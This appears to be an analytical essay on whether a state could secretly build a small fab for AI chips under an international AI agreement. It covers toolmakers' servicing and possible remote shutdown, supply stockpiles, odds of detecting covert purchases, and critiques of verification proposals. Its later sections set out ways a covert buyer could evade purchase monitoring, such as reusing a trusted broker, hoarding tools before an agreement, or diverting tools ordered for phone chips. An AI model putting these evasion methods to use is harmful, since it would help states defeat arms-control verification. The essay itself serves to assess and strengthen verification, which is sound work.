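In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and companies from supporting advanced Chinese fabs without a licence. Within days, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had begun withdrawing employees from YMTC, China's leading maker of memory chips, or were preparing to, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. Dozens of support staff left, and the companies paused upgrades to tools they had installed (SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*). Lam's chief executive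 said the company had stopped shipments and support as required. Caixin's *China Chip Gear Ban May Whack $2.5 Billion Off Lam’s Revenue* (2022) reports that Lam expected to lose $2–2.5 billion in revenue the following year.

McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that American companies had ended all on-site and remote maintenance at advanced Chinese fabs. Yet SMIC's most advanced fab had kept running, expanded its capacity and improved its yields, and YMTC was doing well enough to plan another fab. Unless these companies had replaced all their American tools, they had kept some working for three years without the manufacturers' engineers.

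But this was only a partial test, because other toolmakers stayed. Engineers from allied countries were still working at SMIC and Huawei sites in 2025, and McGuire gives them much of the credit for SMIC's progress. He thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML. He was urging Congress to stop such servicing, so he had reason to stress its importance. Nobody has yet tested his claim by withdrawing ASML's staff.

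Some evidence suggests that Chinese fabs could manage part of the work. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that they were upgrading older ASML machines with parts from the secondary market and engineers from outside firms. The upgrades improved the machines enough to sustain 7-nanometre production. If outside engineers can upgrade a lithography machine, they can presumably do many ordinary repairs. But the supply of secondary-market parts is limited, and a fab that uses outside engineers for some jobs may still call ASML for others.

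A toolmaker could exert more control through software than by withdrawing its staff. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported (via the Bangkok Post) that ASML could remotely shut down the EUV machines it had sold to TSMC. Its anonymous sources described this as a precaution against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. ASML and TSMC declined to comment. TNW (2024) adds that the shutdown would reportedly work through the software updates the machines need during maintenance. ASML says its software "steers and controls" all its lithography systems, but this does not confirm that it can shut them down remotely.

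The report concerned only EUV machines, and a covert fab is more likely to have DUV ones. If the method depends on updates, a machine that stopped receiving them might be safe from it. But the owner would have to keep the machine working on old software, and ASML would have a reason to ask why the updates had stopped.

### How long a small fab could run on its stores

To make 100,000 AI chips a year, the small fab considered earlier would process 230 wafers a month, or 3,470 in the worst case. Its supply needs can only be guessed, but a rough calculation shows which supplies would limit it.

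Suppose the fab exposes each wafer 80 times and uses 3 millilitres of photoresist for each coating. At 230 wafers a month, it would need about 55 litres. Suppose also that each wafer takes 20 litres of acids, peroxide and solvents. For neon there is a better starting point, since TechCentral put chipmakers' consumption at about 540 tonnes a year. CSET's figures for 2021 imply a world capacity of about 3 million wafers a month at 14 nanometres or better. If those wafers had used all the neon, each would have taken 15 grams. (That is probably too high as an average, because older types of chip use neon too, but a fab that relies on multiple patterning would use more than the average.)

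| Supplies for one year | 230 wafers a month | 3,470 wafers a month | What limits the stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers | 2,800 | 42,000 | Little |
| Photoresist | 660 litres | 10,000 litres | Spoils in 6–12 months |
| Acids, peroxide and solvents | 55,000 litres | 830,000 litres | Storage space, and the life of the peroxide |
| Neon | 41 kg | 620 kg | Little |

Cost would not be an obstacle. South Korea paid an average of about $150 a kilogram for Japanese photoresist in 2018, according to import data in Makioka and Zhang. At that price, even the larger amount would cost about $1.5 million, and at ten times the price it would still be around 1 per cent of the cost of the tools. The owner could store several years' worth of wafers and neon and at least a year's worth of most chemicals. Photoresist would expire first, after six to twelve months, and some polishing compounds also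 spoil in about that time.

A missing spare part could stop the fab sooner. If 200 tools each needed four repairs a year, the fab would do 800 repairs. Even if the right part were in stock 99 per cent of the time, eight repairs a year would have to wait, about one every six or seven weeks. Each wait would usually stop a fab that had no duplicate machines. The owner of a country's only fab could not borrow parts from another fab or strip an idle machine, as Chinese fabs can.

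The owner would need a source of fresh photoresist for several years, because the first stock would spoil or run out while the engineers were still finding faults. Even SK hynix took years to get good yields from immersion machines, and a fab uses up photoresist on failed wafers as well as good ones. If the fab worked well from the first day, a year's supply would be enough to make all 100,000 chips, and the owner might not need its sellers again. The source would not necessarily have to be large. Even at 3,470 wafers a month, the fab would use about 830 litres, compared with the 54 tonnes a month that South Korea was importing from Japan in 2024.

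## How secret purchases for a fab would be noticed

A buyer equipping even a small covert fab would have to place hundreds of orders and then keep buying photoresist and spare parts. The fifth condition is that nobody able and willing to stop these purchases notices them before the fab works. Getting it to work could take a long time. Rapidus, which builds openly and with its government's backing, took 22 months to go from breaking ground to its first prototypes.

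### Who would be in a position to notice

The five big toolmakers would have a better chance of noticing secret purchases than Khan's suppliers did, because they sell expensive machines to a small number of fabs and presumably know where they delivered each one. ASML, for example, had a list of all its EUV machines, including the retired ones.

The engineers whom toolmakers send to install and service the machines might also notice something wrong. If they went to the address on the order and found no clean room, they would know the cover story was false. A buyer could keep them away only by installing and servicing the machines without their help.

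Seizures would probably matter less, because customs officers look for goods that don't match their papers. A lithography machine's crates are too large to overlook, but a machine addressed to a real fab under a valid licence would match its papers, even if the buyer meant to move it to another building later.

Intelligence services have done most of the work of finding secret nuclear plants. Baker counts four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. Tips from national intelligence agencies were the main prompt in Syria, North Korea and Iran, while in Iraq the inspectors had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. (An exiled opposition group made Natanz public, but Baker finds persuasive the argument that American intelligence had already told the IAEA.)

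A tip about a covert fab would be harder to confirm than one about a nuclear site. At three suspect sites in Iran, inspectors' samples contained particles of man-made uranium, which Iran struggled to explain. A swab from a covert fab would presumably pick up much the same chemicals as a swab from any other fab.

Insiders are the other likely source of information. A working fab needs far more staff than a buying network does, and any of them might talk. The secret EUV project in Shenzhen gave engineers false names, and two people still described it to Reuters. But they did so about six years after recruiting began, when the prototype already existed.

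All these observers would have to pick out the covert orders from a large lawful trade. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five big toolmakers in 2024, enough to buy roughly 5,000 tools at $7 million each. Suppose that 1 per cent of ordinary orders look odd for innocent reasons, such as a new company or a change of address, and that 10 per cent of a covert fab's orders look odd. If the covert fab bought 200 tools in a year, investigators in China would get about 50 false alarms and 20 real warnings. If the same fab were in a country that normally buys 50 tools a year, they would get 20 real warnings and probably no false alarms.

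Inspectors with access could check even 70 warnings. Baker compares this kind of search to pooled medical testing, in which a cheap test picks out suspicious cases for a more expensive one.

### How the chances add up

Suppose that each purchase has an independent chance *p* of exposing the fab. The chance *P* that at least one of *n* purchases does so is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1 per cent, 10 purchases give a total of about 10 per cent, and 300 purchases give about 95 per cent.

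| Chance for each purchase | 10 purchases | 100 purchases | 300 purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

On the middle assumption, that each purchase carries a 1 per cent chance of exposure, the buyer has a one-in-two chance of being exposed by the 69th of the 300 purchases. The 1 per cent is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. If it were 0.1 per cent, the buyer would have about a three-in-four chance of completing all 300 purchases unnoticed.

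The assumption that orders are independent is a bigger problem, because a network seldom invents a new cover for each one. It finds a broker whom sellers trust, or an employee willing to sign false papers, and uses that person repeatedly. The corrupt staff at MKS Shanghai provided cover for all 11 shipments of gauges to Iran. A cover that worked for the first shipment would probably work for the later ones too.

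Suppose one broker places all 300 orders, and his cover is equally likely to be good or poor. Each order carries a 0.01 per cent risk of exposure if the cover is good and a 1.99 per cent risk if it is poor, so the average is still 1 per cent. Over 300 orders, a good cover would fail about 3 per cent of the time and a poor one almost always. The overall chance of exposure is then about 51 per cent, compared with 95 per cent if each order carried an independent 1 per cent risk.

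Relying on one broker is also a risk for the buyer, because an investigator who catches the broker may learn about every order, whereas one who sees through one of 300 separate covers learns about only one. The messages that American agents recovered from two of Iran's traders revealed years of business.

The model also assumes that somebody acts on the warning. In 1988 Reagan accepted that Pakistan's purchases had triggered the Solarz amendment, then waived it. If there is an even chance that a government has an overriding reason to let the purchases continue, the chance that they produce a warning and the government acts on it falls from 95 per cent to about 48. Further purchases cannot raise it above 50 per cent, because the same reason applies to every warning. Governments strongly committed to an AI agreement might likewise hesitate to accuse a partner over a suspicious invoice.

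Inspectors can also be slow. Baker reports that for 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states that had accepted its stricter inspection rules. A covert fab could draw some suspicion and still succeed if it finished its chips before a similar evaluation ended.

### What proposals for an AI agreement claim

The proposals that treat a covert chip supply chain as a remote danger offer little argument for that view. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that covertly building such a chain "appears very difficult", but only in a brief note in a table, with no calculation or case to support it. The paper is by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to prevent the premature development of superintelligent AI. They add that international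 rules and whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect an attempt.

The paper argues that fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips and that governments could track critical equipment such as EUV machines, which would probably prevent covert production for years. It leaves open whether the raw materials are specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking, and leaves the details to future work.

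Article VI of MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would require the coalition's technical body to monitor chip production and its key inputs, so that no unmonitored supply chain can develop. Any AI chip factory that the body can't monitor would have to stop production. Members could normally sell one another AI chips, but selling chipmaking tools would require the consensus of an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. The council would consider whether the recipient might divert the tools or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues treat tools more strictly because a tool can make chips for many years, while an AI chip is useful for only a few.

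The article leaves the definitions and monitoring methods to an unwritten annex. It also lets members freely sell one another equipment for making advanced non-AI chips. Many tools can make both AI and non-AI chips, so unless the annex closes this gap, a buyer could order them for phone chips and then use them to make AI chips.

The main support in the article's notes for the claim that secret purchases would be noticed is that few firms make the most important items. For example, TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. This is a good argument that a leading-edge fab would have few suppliers, but it is weaker for a fab that used DUV machines, because hundreds of those are already in China.

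Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July 2026, expect covert fabs to remain infeasible for some years and then become feasible as the computing power needed for a violation falls. They argue this in a few sentences and do not calculate how small a useful fab could be now or at what point a state could hide one.

Koopmanschap and Barten are probably right about the direction of the change, but it may be slower than they imply, because a fab that makes fewer chips still needs nearly as many tools. Falling requirements would help a secret fab more by making older types of chip good enough, since it could then do without the scarcest machines. They also argue that governments would lose the ability to find hidden data centres before they lost the ability to find hidden fabs. This is plausible, since by their estimate 100 H100s and their cooling fit in a 12-metre container, whereas 200 chipmaking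 tools need a factory.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives a high readiness rating to watching for the construction of new fabs, meaning that no technical obstacle remains. It gives only a medium rating to controlling equipment and materials and to inspecting fabs, because both would take significant effort to put into practice. *Mechanisms to Verify*, also by MIRI researchers, had rated fab inspections as highly feasible within a year. The two papers use slightly different scales, and Barnett and colleagues call their ratings preliminary.

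Baker comes closest to testing such measures against experience by choosing ones with precedents in nuclear arms control. To find an undeclared fab, governments would look for signs of construction, monitor what fab suppliers sold, and use short-notice inspections to resolve suspicions. Baker describes this scheme to show that reliable verification is possible, not to recommend it.

### A register of tools and other checks

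*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) goes further than most in describing how to track the tools themselves. It proposes that an international body keep a register of critical equipment in three tiers. The first covers chip design software and the main machines, including EUV machines, ion implanters and inspection tools. The second covers parts and consumables, such as photomasks, very pure gases and special photoresists, and the third covers advanced packaging equipment. Firms would have to declare these items, keep tamper-resistant transfer records, and admit inspectors. A firm that broke the rules could lose access to further equipment.

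Al Ramiah and colleagues take as their precedent the American law on conflict minerals, under which companies use documents and outside audits to trace tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold. Tools should be easier to trace than metals, which can be melted down and mixed with metal from other sources. But their list, which they offer only as an example, does not name immersion DUV machines or etching tools, both of which a covert fab would need if it relied on multiple patterning.

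A register would be most useful when inspectors compared it with other records. They could look for a company that bought photoresist but had no registered lithography machine, or one that ordered parts for a tool it had reported as scrapped. The IAEA caught Syria in a similar contradiction. Syria said some material was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration.

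Someone inside a toolmaker could falsify its records. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, the blogger nacicankaya suggests that TSMC protect its records of chip serial numbers by publishing a short code, computed from the whole database, each time it adds entries. The code would not reveal the entries, but if someone later changed an old one, the database would no longer match the published code. Toolmakers could protect a register of machines in the same way, although this would not stop a clerk from entering a false address in the first place.

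Resale needs a separate check because the manufacturer may not take part. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes Blue Lantern, an American programme in which officials can check a buyer of military goods before they issue a licence, before shipment and after delivery. For a used tool, the check after delivery would mean visiting the machine at its new location. An owner could also report a tool as destroyed and keep it, so Baker suggests having inspectors present when chips or chipmaking machines are destroyed.

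Governments could also require toolmakers to report odd orders, as banks do with suspicious payments. In the early 2010s, according to Wasil and colleagues, one bank's report led investigators to an international bribery scheme and resulted in the seizure of more than $100 million. Toolmakers should also have to report orders they refuse. When MKS Shanghai first refused to supply Cheng, he found another way to buy through the same office. A report of that refusal might have given investigators his name before Iran received any of the gauges.

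However, a seller that asks questions may lose the sale, and Applied Materials kept supplying SMIC even after its government warned it directly. Fines can make such sales less attractive, but only if somebody finds out about them. Rewards for whistleblowers give employees a reason to report what their employer would rather ignore. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Wasil and colleagues report that three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million. At those rates, an employee who reported Applied Materials' sales would receive $25–76 million from a penalty as large as the one the company paid.

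Rewards would be less effective inside the country hiding the fab, because its government could stop staff from contacting anybody. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person. This would help at a declared fab or toolmaker, but inspectors can't interview the staff of a fab they haven't found.

### Ways round purchase monitoring

A state with its own toolmakers can avoid foreign sellers altogether, along with their records, their engineers and the customs forms. The obvious response is to inspect the toolmakers, as the IAEA already does for enrichment. Under the stricter rules it adopted in the late 1990s, after missing several secret programmes, states must declare the factories that make centrifuges as well as the plants that use them, and inspectors can generally visit at 24 hours' notice.

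Inspectors could also count new tools as they leave the factory. Scher and colleagues note that a 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles let inspectors at the gates of former missile factories weigh the larger vehicles coming out and x-ray some of them. A company like Aishengna, which plans to make about 20 immersion machines next year, would be fairly easy to monitor this way. But Baker cautions that a later treaty dropped this kind of monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. A secret toolmaker like the Shenzhen laboratory would not be on the list of factories to inspect, so whether it was discovered would depend on its component imports and on how well its staff kept the secret.

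A state could also buy its tools before the agreement begins, when the purchases would not break its rules. If inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of the roughly 343 immersion machines in China, they would miss about five, and three might be enough for a small covert fab. Plan A estimates that governments could trace that share of AI chips, but the same rate would be too low for immersion machines.

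Inspectors could at least learn from ASML's sales records how many machines to look for. An owner could claim to have stripped the missing machines for spares, so the inspectors would have to ask to see what was left. The draft agreement gives members 120 days to list their larger chip clusters, but Article VI sets no deadline for a list of tools. Hoarded tools would still need fresh photoresist, which the owner could take in small amounts from a declared fab.

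Scher and colleagues worry about a more open kind of hoarding, in which a country joins the agreement, builds up its chip industry and then withdraws. Monitoring would record every purchase but wouldn't stop the country from doing this. That is partly why they give the Executive Council a veto over tool transfers and let it cap the number of AI chips that members make each year.

Tools may also disappear from a declared fab. Baker suggests checking the building against its plans to find hidden rooms, and monitoring the gates for machines, parts or undeclared chips. But the owner may not need to move anything if it can develop advanced chips inside an ordinary-looking plant, as Hua Hong reportedly did.

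Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a fab's maximum output from its number of lithography machines. This estimate would be too rough to reveal a small covert line. Ten immersion machines doing 150 exposures an hour could do about 1.1 million exposures a month. A covert line making 230 wafers a month, with 80 exposures each, would use 18,400, or less than 2 per cent of the total, and ordinary breakdowns probably change a fab's output by more than that. Baker instead proposes installing instruments on the machines and comparing their readings with the fab's purchases of materials.

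Barnett and colleagues describe a simpler arrangement, a moratorium on making any new AI chips, and think rival states could easily verify it. It would be easy to check at fabs that had shut down, but fabs that kept making advanced chips for phones could still make AI chips in secret.

Hidden AI chips would also need high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors could watch its makers too. Koopmanschap and Barten count only three: SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. But China is building its own memory production, and inspectors there would have to watch the memory plants as closely as the processor fabs.
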